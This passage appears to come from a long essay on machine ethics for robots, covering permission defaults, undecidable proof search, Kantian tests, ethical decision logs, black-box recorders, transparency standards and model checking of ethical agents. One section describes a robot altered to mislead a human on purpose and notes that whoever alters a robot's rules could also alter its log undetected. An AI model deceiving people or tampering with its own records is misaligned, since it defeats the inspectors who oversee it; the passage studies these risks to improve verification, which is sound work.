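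The proof rule protects Ben only if the code is narrowly drafted. Suppose the code includes the harmless-looking line "the robot may answer visitors' questions". The robot can then prove that it may answer Ben's brother, who gets the results under either rule. A broad duty has the same effect, because whatever is obligatory is also permitted. If a code requires attacks on enemy convoys without exception, a weapon using the proof rule can prove that it may attack a convoy parked beside a reservoir. The choice of default therefore matters less the more broad rules the code contains. The scope of an express permission can also be unclear. Governatori and colleagues ask whether an act that follows logically from a strongly permitted one is itself strongly permitted. *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic* (Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, 2024) analyses strong permission across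 a family of logics.

### When waiting does harm

Suppose the ward robot is lifting Ben from his bed into a wheelchair when the fire alarm goes off, and its ethical code has no rule for alarms during a lift. It can't prove that it may finish the lift, or that it may put Ben back. The proof rule requires it to suspend its behaviour, so Ben stays in the air while the overseers decide what to do.

The robot probably couldn't prove that it may hold him there, since the code doesn't cover that either. Von Wright identified the logical difficulty. If everything not expressly permitted is forbidden, and this applies to omissions as well as acts, then wherever the code doesn't cover an act, both doing it and refraining from it are forbidden, and nobody could comply. The principle is workable only if the code permits one or the other in every possible case, which would again require a complete inventory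 of acts.

A weaker principle avoids the contradiction by forbidding only *acts* that are not expressly permitted, so the robot may always refrain where the code is silent. Bringsjord and colleagues in effect chose this principle, since their robot needs a proof to act but not to stop. Von Wright pointed out that it is equally consistent to forbid every *omission* that is not expressly permitted, which would allow action wherever the code is silent. There is no logical reason to prefer either version, so the designer makes a moral judgement in treating inaction as the safe option. That judgement is reasonable for a weapon, but much less so for a robot whose job is to help people.

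The intensive care example has the same problem. One of its two wrongs is delaying painkillers for a patient in extreme pain. If the theorem prover could not settle whether the robot may give the drug, suspending the robot while people worked out the answer would cause such a delay.

Consulting people makes sense when they are nearby and there is time. *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!* (Bringsjord, 2006) makes human help a standing requirement, "because machines are such dim reasoners." But in Winfield's rescue trials, the robot had to choose its next action about every half second, and stopping to call someone would have let the "human" walk into the hole.

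A robot with a veto system can also fail to act. Dennis and Fisher observe that most of the ethical reasoners they surveyed only veto or rank actions that the underlying controller has suggested. If the controller never suggests a rescue, a veto cannot produce one, and if the ethical component rejects every suggestion, the robot does nothing. When they wrote, researchers in Bristol were trying to let the ethical component request more options if none of the suggested ones was good enough.

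A designer can reduce paralysis by writing explicit permissions for emergencies. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a rule that bans driving at weekends when air pollution is high but permits using the car in an emergency. A ward robot's code could say that in an emergency it may do whatever reduces the danger to a patient. That would get Ben out of the hoist, but it faces the same main objection as the veto rule, because it would also allow any action that the robot calculates will reduce danger, including many that the designer never imagined.

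### What the authors did not foresee

The veto rule resembles a respected legal principle, *nullum crimen sine lege* ("no crime without a law"). It is also easier to state consistently. Von Wright noted that a code can permit both doing something and refraining from it without contradiction, so a lawgiver can permit everything not already forbidden without listing every possible act.

But this principle exists to protect people from being unfairly punished for breaking a rule that nobody had made. On one of von Wright's two readings, it limits an authority's right to punish rather than defining what its subjects may do. It is hard to see why a ward robot would need that protection. Where the law is silent, people usually still have manners and a conscience to guide them. Most visitors who overheard Ben's results would know not to repeat them, although no law forbids it. A robot whose only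 ethical guidance is its code would have nothing else to stop it from repeating them.

The veto rule is therefore most defensible where the worst actions are few and well known, and where a mistake about anything else does little damage. A floor-cleaning robot might meet both conditions. The more things a robot can do, the more its makers have to foresee, and they get no warning when they miss something, because the robot acts anyway.

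### When the search for a proof runs out of time

So far, "the robot can't derive it" has meant that no derivation exists, but in practice a program may just not have found one yet. Many theorem provers work in *first-order logic*, which can express "for all" and "there exists", and Bringsjord and colleagues planned to translate their deontic logics into it. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that first-order logic is *undecidable*, which means that no algorithm can determine, for every claim and every set of premises, whether the claim follows. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if one exists, but it may run forever if none does, and there is no general way to tell whether a search that is still running will ever succeed.

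Sometimes a program can show that no proof exists by finding a *counter-model*, a possible situation in which all the premises are true and the claim is false. For Ben's results, one counter-model would be a hospital where every line of the code holds and telling the brother is forbidden, and another would be a hospital where every line holds and telling him is permitted. Together they prove that the code is silent on whether to tell him. A search that times out doesn't prove this, but a robot using negation as failure with a time limit would treat a timeout as if no proof existed. A program can't always find a counter-model, because for some claims the only ones are infinite.

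If the prover times out, the proof robot may refuse to do something its code permits, and the veto robot may do something its code forbids if it hasn't yet proved the prohibition. The veto robot's makers then can't even claim that it did nothing forbidden. Faster provers would make both mistakes rarer, but no prover can rule them out for first-order logic as a whole.

Designers can avoid undecidability by using a less expressive logic. The deontic logic in the intensive care example is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether a conclusion follows. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge, however, that even Asimov's first law requires a more expressive logic. They estimated that a robot's code and background knowledge would come to no more than about four million formulas, which they thought provers could already handle quickly enough in 2006. But even decidable problems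 can take too long to solve, and Dennis and Fisher report that most of the systems in their survey had made some compromise to work in real time.

### Kant's test as a way to fill the gaps

A designer could give the robot a general test for any act instead of a list of acts. In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) objects that existing systems assume people can list their moral intuitions in advance. Olson instead builds a logic around Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on a maxim one could will as a universal law. A maxim has the form "I will do this action for this purpose". Testing a maxim means supposing that the agent wills both a world in which everyone with that purpose acts the same way and to act on the maxim in that world, then checking for a contradiction.

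In Olson's first example, Karli wants to get travel money by falsely promising to repay Jan. If everyone who wanted travel money did this, nobody would believe such promises, so they would not produce any money. Karli would be willing both that the false promise works and that it doesn't. Karli's maxim is therefore impermissible.

Olson defines a maxim as permissible exactly when no contradiction can be derived, so an action passes unless it can be proved wrong in the logic, as under the veto rule. Olson's default, that a maxim which cannot be proved permissible is not permissible, is therefore less cautious than it sounds. The definition correctly permits a surgeon to cut a willing patient to save the patient's life, which a flat ban on harm would forbid. Olson concedes that it may give the wrong answer when somebody describes an action badly. If Karli's murder of Jan is entered as "destroys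 a collection of cells", which is true but incomplete, the maxim may pass.

The test also depends on which facts are in the knowledge base. Olson's proof against Karli uses three background facts, one of which is that people believe promises to repay only if others do not break theirs. Without that fact, the proof fails, and unless the program can find another proof, it will conclude that Karli may lie to Jan.

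## What can an inspector learn from a robot's explicit beliefs?

A robot that lacks a relevant fact can reason correctly and still do the wrong thing. One attraction of explicit beliefs is that a person can read through them and find what is missing. The robot that Bremner and colleagues built in 2019 is a good test of how well this works, because they published its rules, its code and the data from its trials. (They also verified the rules formally, which is a separate kind of evidence.)

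### How the robot chooses

Many robot controllers have three layers. The top layer sets a goal, such as fetching a beer from the fridge. The middle layer breaks the goal into tasks, such as walking to the fridge, and the bottom layer turns each task into movements. Bremner and colleagues put their ethical layer between the tasks and the movements.

They tried it on two NAOs, which are small humanoid robots. One NAO ran the ethical layer and the other played a human. The arena held two objects, and the experimenters labelled object A dangerous and object B safe. Each possible task was just a place to walk to. About once a second, the ethical layer went through four steps:

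1. It simulated each task to predict where the robot and the "human" would end up. The simulation assumed that the human walks in a straight line towards an object, does not know which objects are dangerous, and stops on coming within half a metre of the robot.
2. It gave each task five scores: the human's distance from danger, the robot's distance from danger, the robot's distance from its objective, how far the robot would walk, and how long it would wait for the human at a meeting point.
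3. If every proposed task left the human too close to danger, it added a belief that "proactive" tasks were needed. A rule responded to that belief by calling a planner, which proposed three points on the human's path where the robot could step in. The layer then simulated and scored those too.
4. It compared all the tasks and recorded the best one as the current task, which the robot then carried out.

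An earlier robot from the same laboratory had combined its scores into a single number, which made its decisions hard to explain. The 2019 robot keeps the scores separate and compares any two tasks in a fixed order, stopping at the first difference:

1. Prefer the task that keeps the human farther from danger.
2. If a human has ordered the robot to go somewhere, prefer the task that takes it closer to that place.
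3. Prefer the task that keeps the robot farther from danger.
4. If the human is close to danger, prefer the shorter walk. Otherwise, prefer the longer wait at the meeting point.

The first three comparisons represent Asimov's laws. The team added the fourth as a tie-breaker because longer walks make the robot more likely to fall over and longer waits make errors in the predicted paths more likely.

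Each of the first three comparisons also has a threshold, beyond which a task counts as good enough. In most trials, the threshold for human danger was 1.5 metres. Two tasks that left the human 1.6 and 2.4 metres from object A would therefore tie, and the next comparison would decide between them.

### Five trials

| Trial | The "human" | The robot's objective | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
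| Self-preservation | stood still | A, with no order | went to B instead |
| Obedience | stood still | A, on the human's order | went to A |
| Rescue | walked towards A | B, with no order | intercepted the human, then went to B |
| Rescue against orders | walked towards A | A, on the human's order | intercepted the human, then went to A |
| Rescue with tie-breaker | walked towards A | B, with no order | intercepted the human nearer to A, then went to B |

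The team switched the tie-breaker off for the first four of the five trials. The robot did what its code required in all five, including ignoring an order for as long as the human was in danger.

Each row describes a single run. Bremner and colleagues call these runs representative of several with the same settings, but they report no success rates, so the trials show that the robot can do these things but not how reliably. No trial involved two people in danger at once, the situation in which Winfield's earlier robot dithered.

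The robot also had unusually good information, and it walked twice as fast as the human it had to intercept. Four cameras tracked reflective markers on the robots and objects 30 times a second, and the experimenters supplied the labels "dangerous" and "safe". The trials therefore hardly tested whether the robot could form accurate beliefs for itself, though the setup was sensible for a first demonstration of ethical reasoning.

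### Reading a decision from the log

The robot's recorder stores the positions of everything in the arena, the candidate tasks and their scores, the robot's beliefs, the rule it applied and the result of each comparison, all with time stamps. From the log of the third trial, an inspector could reconstruct the decision to rescue the human:

1. The human was moving, and object A was the closest object to its line of travel. The program inferred that A was its goal, so the robot believed that the human was in danger.
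2. The controller had proposed walking to A or walking to B. In the simulation, both let the human get within 1.5 metres of A, so the planner added three interception points, i1, i2 and i3, with i1 the earliest on the human's path.
3. Point i3 was too late to keep the human 1.5 metres away. Points i1 and i2 were both good enough.
4. Nobody had given the robot an order, so the second comparison did not apply.
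5. Both remaining points brought the robot itself within 1.5 metres of A, but i1 was farther away than i2. The robot chose i1.

This is a good explanation because it accounts for both the robot's choice and the options it rejected, including B, where it had been going. It is also specific enough to check. If the log showed a better score for i2 than for i1 on the robot's own safety, the inspector would know that something had malfunctioned.

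The log can also reveal some of the robot's mistakes. In this trial, the robot reached the human from the side because the simulation's estimate of the walking time was wrong. An inspector could find this error by comparing the predicted positions with the recorded ones.

Reading the rules without the thresholds would be misleading, however. In the fifth trial the robot chose i2 over i1 after two changes. The tie-breaker was now on and favoured the longer wait at i2, and the team had cut the danger thresholds from 1.5 metres to 1 metre, so both points now counted as safe enough for the robot. Had the threshold stayed at 1.5 metres, the third comparison would presumably have picked i1 again, and the tie-breaker would not have been used. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds embody part of the robot's ethics. For example, a high threshold for danger to the robot makes it more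 likely to protect itself.

### Beliefs that are not there

Two rules select a task. They differ only in the tie-breaker, and the belief `danger_close` determines which one applies:

```
choose the best task, breaking ties by shorter walk,  if danger_close
choose the best task, breaking ties by longer wait,   if not danger_close
```

The `not` here is negation as failure, so the robot applies the second rule if the human is close to danger but the robot fails to detect it. The log would then show the same beliefs as if the robot had measured the distance and found the human far away, since `danger_close` is absent in both cases.

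The damage would be small in this robot because the rule only breaks ties. At worst, the robot would probably wait for the human at a point closer to the danger than it should.

Much more depends on the belief that proactive tasks are needed, because without it the planner never runs and the robot has no rescue to choose. In the first two trials, the human stood still, so the program inferred no goal and the robot believed that the human was safe. This belief was true, because the human was at its starting place, well away from object A. But if the program draws the same conclusion wherever a motionless person is, it would also treat someone who had collapsed beside the hazard as safe.

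An inspector who read only the beliefs in that case would find nothing wrong, because the log would contain no rescue plans and no entry noting their absence. The recorded positions would reveal the problem by showing a person right next to object A. Raw sensor data therefore belongs in the log alongside the beliefs, even though it is much harder to read. It would not reveal a hazard that the sensors had also missed.

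### Flight recorders for robots

The recorder in this robot came from a proposal by Winfield and Jirotka (2017). In *The case for an ethical black box*, they argued that every robot should carry one, because without it investigators may be unable to find out why an accident happened or who was responsible.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea of a data recorder for robots into a draft technical standard. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

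The draft standard specifies much less than Bremner and colleagues recorded. Its field for the robot's decision and the reason for it is optional, as are its sensor fields. In the sample record, the reason for a left turn is simply "obstacle detected". The draft has no dedicated field for beliefs or for the rules in force, although manufacturers can add their own fields. A recorder could therefore meet the draft standard without storing anything about how the robot reasoned. The draft was labelled version 0.1 and invited comments. The project's page of *publications and useful links*, which runs to February 2025, lists no later version.

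A mock accident gives some idea of what such recorders can do in practice. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers acted out events in a warehouse where one worker, "Paul", wore a powered exoskeleton. Paul scuffled with a colleague, who fell. Later, while working alone, Paul was hit by a falling box. Two volunteer investigators who had not watched any of this then interviewed the cast and examined the log.

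Every value in the log had dropped to zero at the time of the accident with the box, so the investigators concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. This was correct, as the organisers had planned the power cut. The evidence about the scuffle was less clear. The log showed no arm movements, which suggested that Paul had not pushed his colleague, but an unplanned fault had kept the muscle-sensor readings out of the log. The investigators therefore reported this conclusion with low confidence.

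The investigators handled the gap in the sensor data more sensibly than a program using negation as failure, which would have concluded that there was no push. They also recommended an alarm to warn the wearer when those sensors fail. The exoskeleton did not reason with explicit beliefs, so the exercise tested the recorder, not whether an inspector could read a robot's reasons.

### A scale for transparency

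The engineering association IEEE has a published standard on the subject, IEEE 7001, which it approved in December 2021. IEEE (2022) lists it as active and offers it free of charge. The standard sets out levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for five groups of people: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, summarised the levels in the draft for two of the groups, as they apply to robots:

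| Level | Accident investigators | Users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a device that records and plays back the robot's surroundings | a manual |
| 2 | a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements | an interactive version of the manual |
| 3 | a log that follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions | a "why did you just do that?" function |
| 4 | a log that also gives the reasons for those decisions | a "what would you do if...?" function |
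| 5 | tools for visualising the log | not defined |

Explicit beliefs are most useful at levels 3 and 4. A robot can answer a "why" question from its log, and it could answer a "what if" question by adding an imaginary belief and running its rules without moving.

The levels for investigators are cumulative, so the robot of Bremner and colleagues would probably reach only level 2. Its log gives reasons, which level 4 requires, but it does not follow an existing logging standard, which level 3 requires. In 2021 there was no such standard for robots in general, and the black box draft was meant to provide one.

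An inspector also learns little from IEEE 7001 compliance alone. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for one of the groups, so a robot that comes with a manual could qualify. Winfield and colleagues warn that calling a system "compliant" without giving its level for each group would be misleading. The levels also measure how much people can find out about a robot, so a robot that logged bad reasons for its decisions could still score highly.

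### Do the explanations help people?

A robot's explanation may be complete and still not help the person who reads it. A few studies have examined explanations from BDI agents, and the results are less encouraging than one might expect from the case for readable beliefs.

In *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, 20 trainees compared four ways of explaining the behaviour of virtual characters in a training exercise and said which they found most useful. Their answers are helpful to designers, but people may find an explanation useful even if they have misunderstood the agent.

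Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, examined whether shorter explanations work better. The running example is an agent that wants coffee. It can use a staff card to get coffee from the kitchen, visit a colleague who has a machine, or pay at a shop. Suppose it fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. A full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

- it wanted kitchen coffee;
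- it had its own card;
- a staff card was available;
- the colleague was not in her office;
- it preferred its own card to a borrowed one;
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If someone asks why the robot used its own card *instead of* borrowing one, only two of these matter: it had its own card and preferred to use it.

Winikoff tested such answers on people and found some evidence that they preferred the shorter, contrastive ones, and that these increased trust, the sense of understanding and confidence that the system was correct. But Winikoff found no clear benefit from giving an explanation rather than none, and in some situations a full explanation was worse.

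These measures only partly fit an inspector's needs. People can think they understand a robot when they don't, and more trust is an improvement only if the robot deserves it. An explanation that reveals a robot acted on a false belief should make people trust the robot less. A better test would give people logs from several robots, some with a faulty belief or rule, and count how many faults they found. It would also be worth testing trained investigators, who may learn much more from a full explanation than members of the public do.

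In the coffee example, "The colleague was not in her office" sounds like something the agent has checked. But if the agent uses negation as failure, the sentence may mean only that the agent had no record of her being there. An explanation generated from the agent's beliefs would use the same sentence in both cases unless the designer had distinguished them.

### Reading the rules

The selection rules of Bremner and colleagues fit on a single page, but a larger system is harder to keep readable. Their robot takes the first rule that applies, so an inspector cannot be sure that a rule will take effect without checking every rule above it, which would be very laborious with two thousand rules. Bringsjord and colleagues allowed for four million formulas. An inspector would forget most of them before finishing, because reading them at ten seconds each, eight hours a day, would take nearly four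 years.

Inspectors could instead read only the parts that led to a particular action, as in the coffee example. This helps a great deal, but in the plans that Winikoff generated at random, some full explanations of a single action still had 25 parts. It also works best after the event, when the inspector knows which action to ask about. Someone who wants to know beforehand whether the robot will ever do anything terrible would need a program to check all of the rules together.

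Short rules can mislead readers too, because of the names in them. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that programmers would call a procedure "UNDERSTAND" and then assume that it understood something. McDermott advised renaming it "G0034" to see whether anyone was still convinced.

If `danger_close` were renamed `G0034`, a reader would have to look up what makes the program add the belief, and would find that it concerns the distance between a person and an object that somebody has labelled dangerous. The English word "danger" also covers wet floors, falling shelves and heart attacks, none of which this robot could represent. Bremner and colleagues argue that the labels on their thresholds make the effects transparent to human readers. The labels make the program easier to follow, but they can also lead readers to credit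 the robot with knowledge it doesn't have.

### Checking the rules that run

Inspection is useful only if the robot runs the same rules the inspector has read. The two can differ by accident, and the paper by Bremner and colleagues seems to contain an example. According to the text, a task is better if it leaves the human farther from danger. Under the formal definition, read literally, a task is better if it leaves the human closer to danger. The robot behaved in the trials as the text describes, so the error is almost certainly in the printed formula, not the program. But an inspector who trusted the formula would have wrongly predicted that the robot would let people walk into danger.

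It can also happen on purpose. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) had one NAO help another, again playing a human, in a simple game. The human had to walk to one of two buttons. One brought a reward and the other a penalty, and only the helper knew which was which. If the helper predicted that the human was heading for the wrong button, it waved its arms to point out the right one.

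The helper chose its actions by scoring the predicted outcome for each player. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed one line of the code:

```
helpful:      value = outcome for the human
competitive:  value = outcome for the robot
aggressive:   value = -(outcome for the human)
```

The competitive robot ignored the human and went to the rewarded button itself. The aggressive robot waited until the human was heading for the correct button, then pointed to the wrong one. It gained nothing by doing so and differed from the helpful robot only by a minus sign.

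This robot used numerical scores instead of BDI rules, but a BDI robot is just as easy to alter. Reversing the first comparison in the robot of Bremner and colleagues would make it prefer the tasks that left people closest to danger. The altered robot could have the same beliefs as the original, all of them true, so an inspector who examined only the beliefs could not tell the helpful robot from the malicious one. Similarly, the aggressive robot needed a true belief about which button was right in order to point to the other one.

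Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots verify their ethical rules with a secure server, which would disable any robot that failed the check. They thought this feasible but unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker, and concluded that preventing misuse would take legislation. A good log would also help, because it would show a robot with a reversed comparison repeatedly choosing the tasks with the worst scores for human safety. But whoever alters the rules may also be able to alter the log. The 2022 black box draft protects its records with a non-cryptographic checksum, which catches accidental damage but not deliberate tampering, since anyone who changes a record can calculate a new checksum.

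## What can be proved about a robot's choices?

In model checking, a program runs an agent's rules on every possible combination of inputs and tests whether a stated property always holds. Researchers have used it on agents that make ethical choices for a robot, an aircraft and a house.

### How a model checker works

Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, illustrates the method with a vehicle that has two rules:

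```
stop         if obstacle.
follow_path  if path.
```

Suppose the agent takes the first rule that applies. The property to prove is that whenever the agent believes there is an obstacle, it tries to stop:

```
always ( B(obstacle) -> eventually D(stop) )
```

"Always" and "eventually" come from *temporal logic*, which deals with claims about how things change over time. `B(obstacle)` means that "obstacle" is among the agent's beliefs, and `D(stop)` means that the agent attempts to stop. The check then runs like this:

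1. The researchers list the beliefs that can arrive from outside. Here there are two, "obstacle" and "path". Each can be present or absent, which makes four combinations.
2. The model checker gives the agent one combination and runs one cycle of its reasoning.
3. The inputs may change before the next cycle, so the model checker carries on from the resulting state with each of the four combinations in turn.
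4. When a run ends, or reaches a state that the model checker has already examined, it backtracks to the last point where an input arrived and tries a different one. This is why the search can finish even though the vehicle could drive for ever.
5. If the property fails on any run, the model checker reports that run as a *counterexample*. If it exhausts the possibilities without finding one, it has proved the property.

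The property holds with the rules in this order but fails if a programmer swaps them. The counterexample is a run in which the agent keeps believing there is both an obstacle and a path, and follows the path every time.

The theorem is that a vehicle will try to stop if it believes there is an obstacle. This remains true if the camera misses a child in the road and the vehicle drives on, or if the vehicle tries to stop and the brakes fail. Michael Fisher, who co-wrote most of the studies below, told a 2015 workshop that verifying an agent covers what it tries to do and why, not what the whole system does.

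Most of these studies use a tool called Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) explains that, for some agent languages, AJPF can check the program that the agent will actually run. The paper's example property, that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location, is also a claim about a belief. The method does not depend on AJPF, and *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* lists model checkers for other BDI languages.

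### A rescue on a five-by-five grid

The first ethical robot to go through this process was a version of one that Winfield's team had tested beside a virtual hole. The original trials used small wheeled robots called e-pucks. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014) reports that when two "humans" headed for the hole, the ethical robot saved one in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, wanted to supplement these trials with proofs. Because AJPF works on Java and the robot ran on Python, they wrote a new version of the robot's decision-making. The original added up weighted scores for each action. The new version kept only the actions with the least bad predicted outcomes for humans, narrowed those down to the least bad for the robot, and then picked whichever took the robot closest to its goal.

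They also needed a world with a finite number of states, so they replaced the arena with a grid of 25 squares and put the hole in the middle. The robot and two humans started in a column along one side. At each step the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

AJPF proved that the robot always reached its target. It could not prove that no human ever fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human about to fall, and the robot could not cross without falling in first. The team therefore proved a weaker property, stated in Dennis's talk as the human not falling if the robot can always find a safe path whenever it believes the human is in danger. The formula itself concludes only that the robot never comes to believe the human has fallen. This makes little difference in the grid, because the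 simulated environment reported every danger and every safe path correctly.

The team proved this for each of the two humans, even though the robot has to abandon one of them if both are about to fall. Whenever both were about to fall in the model, the hole was between the robot and the second human, so there was no safe path and the theorem did not apply. This was an accident of the set-up, because the robot could not detect any danger until the humans had moved, and by then it had always gone to the same far corner.

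The team then passed the model to PRISM, a model checker that computes probabilities. The first human never fell into the hole, and the second fell with a probability of 0.71875. The theorem about the second human is therefore true in a model where that human usually falls.

Since the first human never falls in the model, its figures can be set beside those from the trials:

| Outcome | E-puck trials | Grid model |
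|---|---|---|
| both humans saved | 9% | 28% |
| one saved | 48% | 72% |
| neither saved | 42% | 0% |

The model never predicts the worst result, which happened in 14 of the real runs. Winfield attributed those failures to dithering, but the modelled robot can reach any square in one step, so it loses no time by changing direction. Dennis and colleagues blame the mismatch mainly on this crude movement, and also on simulated humans who moved at random instead of walking steadily towards the hole.

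### Checking the decision component alone

The same team also checked the decision component without a grid, giving it four unnamed actions. For each action, the simulated environment could predict any selection of four bad outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a collision for the human and a collision for the robot. That makes 16 possible predictions for each action and 65,536 combinations for all four, and AJPF explored every one.

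One theorem states that if the component selects an action that it predicts will put the human in the hole, then it predicts the same for every other action. A second theorem, on the robot's own safety, states that if the component selects an action that it predicts will put the robot in the hole, then it predicts that every alternative will put the robot or the human in the hole, or involve the human in a collision.

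These theorems are better than the one about the grid because they don't depend on where the hole is or how fast anyone moves. They establish that the component has the priorities its designers intended, but they take the robot's predictions as given. If the robot's internal simulation wrongly predicts that the human will be safe if the robot stands still, the component may well select standing still. The human would then fall into the hole even though both theorems are true.

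### Proving that a robot follows Asimov's laws

In the 2015 study, somebody had to rewrite the robot's program by hand before checking it. Bremner and colleagues reduced this problem for the robot in their NAO trials with software that translates its ethical rules from Python into a form AJPF can check. The software accepts only rules written in a restricted style, and it treats the rest of the Python program as part of the environment. AJPF still checked a model built from the code, and for full assurance the team recommended developing a model checker that works on Python directly.

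The robot chooses between tasks by comparing distances. Because there are infinitely many possible distances, the team gave the agent only the results of the comparisons. For example, either task 1 is better for the human's safety, or task 2 is better, or neither is. The model checker also varied whether the agent believed that the human was close to danger.

The three properties, one for each of Asimov's laws, come to this:

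- If the robot has chosen task 1, it has not calculated that task 2 would be safer for the human.
- If the chosen task leaves the robot farther than task 2 from where a human ordered it to go, the robot has calculated that task 2 would put the human in more danger.
- If the chosen task is more dangerous for the robot than task 2, the robot has calculated that task 2 would be worse either for the human or for carrying out the order.

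All three are about what the robot has calculated. None of them rules out a human coming to harm, as Asimov's first law does.

The checks ran on an ordinary desktop computer:

| Tasks to choose from | Assumptions about the comparisons | States | Time for each property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none on transitivity | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| 3 | none on transitivity | unknown | abandoned after a week |
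| 3 | transitive and antisymmetric | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

One extra task makes such a difference because the number of combinations multiplies with each new pair of tasks. Two tasks form one pair, and each of the three laws gives one of three results for it, so there are 27 combinations before counting the tie-breakers. Three tasks form three pairs, so there are 27 × 27 × 27, or 19,683.

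The assumptions in the last row came from a failed proof. The team tried to show that the robot always ends up choosing one of the three tasks, but AJPF quickly found a counterexample in which it chose none. The simulated environment picked the result of each comparison independently, so it could rank task 1 above task 2, task 2 above task 3, and task 3 above task 1. The robot's selection rule applies only if one task is the best, and in this case none is, so the robot does nothing.

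Real distances can't form a circle like this, so the team told the model checker to consider only *transitive* comparisons, where if task 1 beats task 2 and task 2 beats task 3, then task 1 beats task 3. They also required the overall ranking to be transitive and *antisymmetric*, so that no two tasks could beat each other. With the impossible cases excluded, AJPF proved in about three days that the robot always chooses a task. The smaller search also let it finish checking the three laws.

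The team backed these assumptions with informal proofs based on simple facts about objects in space, and noted that a monitor could check for violations while the robot runs. They also assumed that no two tasks get exactly the same score. If two tasks tied on everything, including the final tie-breaker, neither would be best and the robot would again do nothing. Such ties should be very rare with measured distances.

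More awkwardly, the proof covers only three tasks, while the robot in the rescue trials chose between five. Bremner and colleagues considered three sufficient because the planner generates three interception points, but the robot adds those points to the tasks it already has. Five tasks form ten pairs, which would mean about 200 trillion combinations even without the tie-breakers. The result very probably carries over to five tasks, since the program only ever compares two at a time, but that is a human argument that AJPF did not check.

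Somebody also has to check that the formula matches the property. Two of the three formulas printed in the paper do not match their descriptions. As printed, the formula for the first law requires that the chosen task is *not* better for the human than the alternative. The robot would violate this whenever it chose a task because that task was safer for the human, so AJPF would have rejected the formula.

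The printed formula for the third law has the opposite problem. Two symbols seem to be swapped, so it applies only when the robot has chosen task 1 although task 2 is safer for the human. This robot never does that. In logic, an "if" statement whose condition is never met counts as true, so AJPF would have passed the formula no matter how reckless the robot was with its own safety. These are probably printing errors, and readers can check the public code. But an error that makes a proof succeed trivially is easier to miss than one that makes it fail.

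### An aircraft with no good options

The robot's laws have a fixed order, and it applies them to every task. Earlier work used ethical reasoning only in emergencies. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues designed an agent for an uncrewed aircraft and assumed that the agent's ordinary plans were already ethical. If the agent has no plan, or its plan isn't working, it gets new ones from a separate planner. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, and the agent ranks the plans by the gravity and number of those violations.

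In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. The agent turns left, which would damage the aircraft and the runway lights. Turning right would damage the aircraft and might hit a member of staff, while carrying straight on might hit an aircraft with people on board.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, proved that such an agent chooses the most ethical plan available, "to the best of its beliefs". Dennis's talk lists three ways they varied the inputs. They first used unnamed plans and tried every combination of concerns the plans could violate. They then used fixed plans and tried every combination of available plans, and finally every combination of successful plans.

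The second of these covered an emergency landing. The aircraft might be able to land in an empty field, on an empty public road, in a field with power lines or in a field containing people. AJPF confirmed that it would land on the road only if the planner's options included no field labelled as empty. If the planner had overlooked walkers in a field labelled as empty, the aircraft would land among them and the theorem would still be true.

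The code for the brake scenario also contains a closed-world assumption, in a rule that amounts to this:

```
all_well if not brakes_failed.
```

Suppose the brakes have failed but no sensor has reported it. The agent concludes that nothing is wrong and continues its normal take-off, heading for the aircraft in front. It does not request other plans, so it has no alternatives to compare. It might eventually detect that its plan wasn't working, perhaps too late to turn. It would still have chosen the best plan it had, given its beliefs.

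A model checker that tries every input would include this case, but only as the input "no report of brake failure". The agent responds to that input as its designers intended. To represent the accident, the model would need a separate variable for whether the brakes actually work.

### A house that believes there is a fire

People may want a machine's priorities to change with the circumstances. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues built a smart-home agent that can turn on the lights, turn on a games console or evacuate the house. Each context pairs a condition with changes to the agent's values. At night, for example, sleeping residents gain nothing from being able to see, so the agent has less reason to turn on the lights.

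The tests covered a utilitarian agent, which picks the action with the best total consequences, and a Kantian one, which refuses to use anybody merely as a means. The utilitarian agent turns on the console to keep noisy children quiet while a parent watches television. The Kantian agent does so only if the parent is wrapping presents, because then the children benefit as well.

With values changing all the time, a homeowner might reasonably worry that some combination of settings would stop the house from evacuating in a fire. The team checked every combination of contexts and every sequence of changes between them, and proved this property for both versions:

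```
always ( B(fire) -> eventually D(evacuate) )
```

The theorem means that whenever the house believes there is a fire, it will eventually attempt an evacuation. It sets no deadline and doesn't guarantee that anyone gets out. Its most important limit is that it depends on what the house believes. The agent uses the closed-world assumption to decide which context it is in, so if "fire" is not among its beliefs, it treats the house as not being on fire. The theorem would still hold if a dead smoke alarm left the agent adjusting the lights for a normal evening while the house burned.

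The check is still useful for its intended purpose. If a homeowner changes the settings and the property fails, the counterexample will show a situation where the house would ignore a fire.

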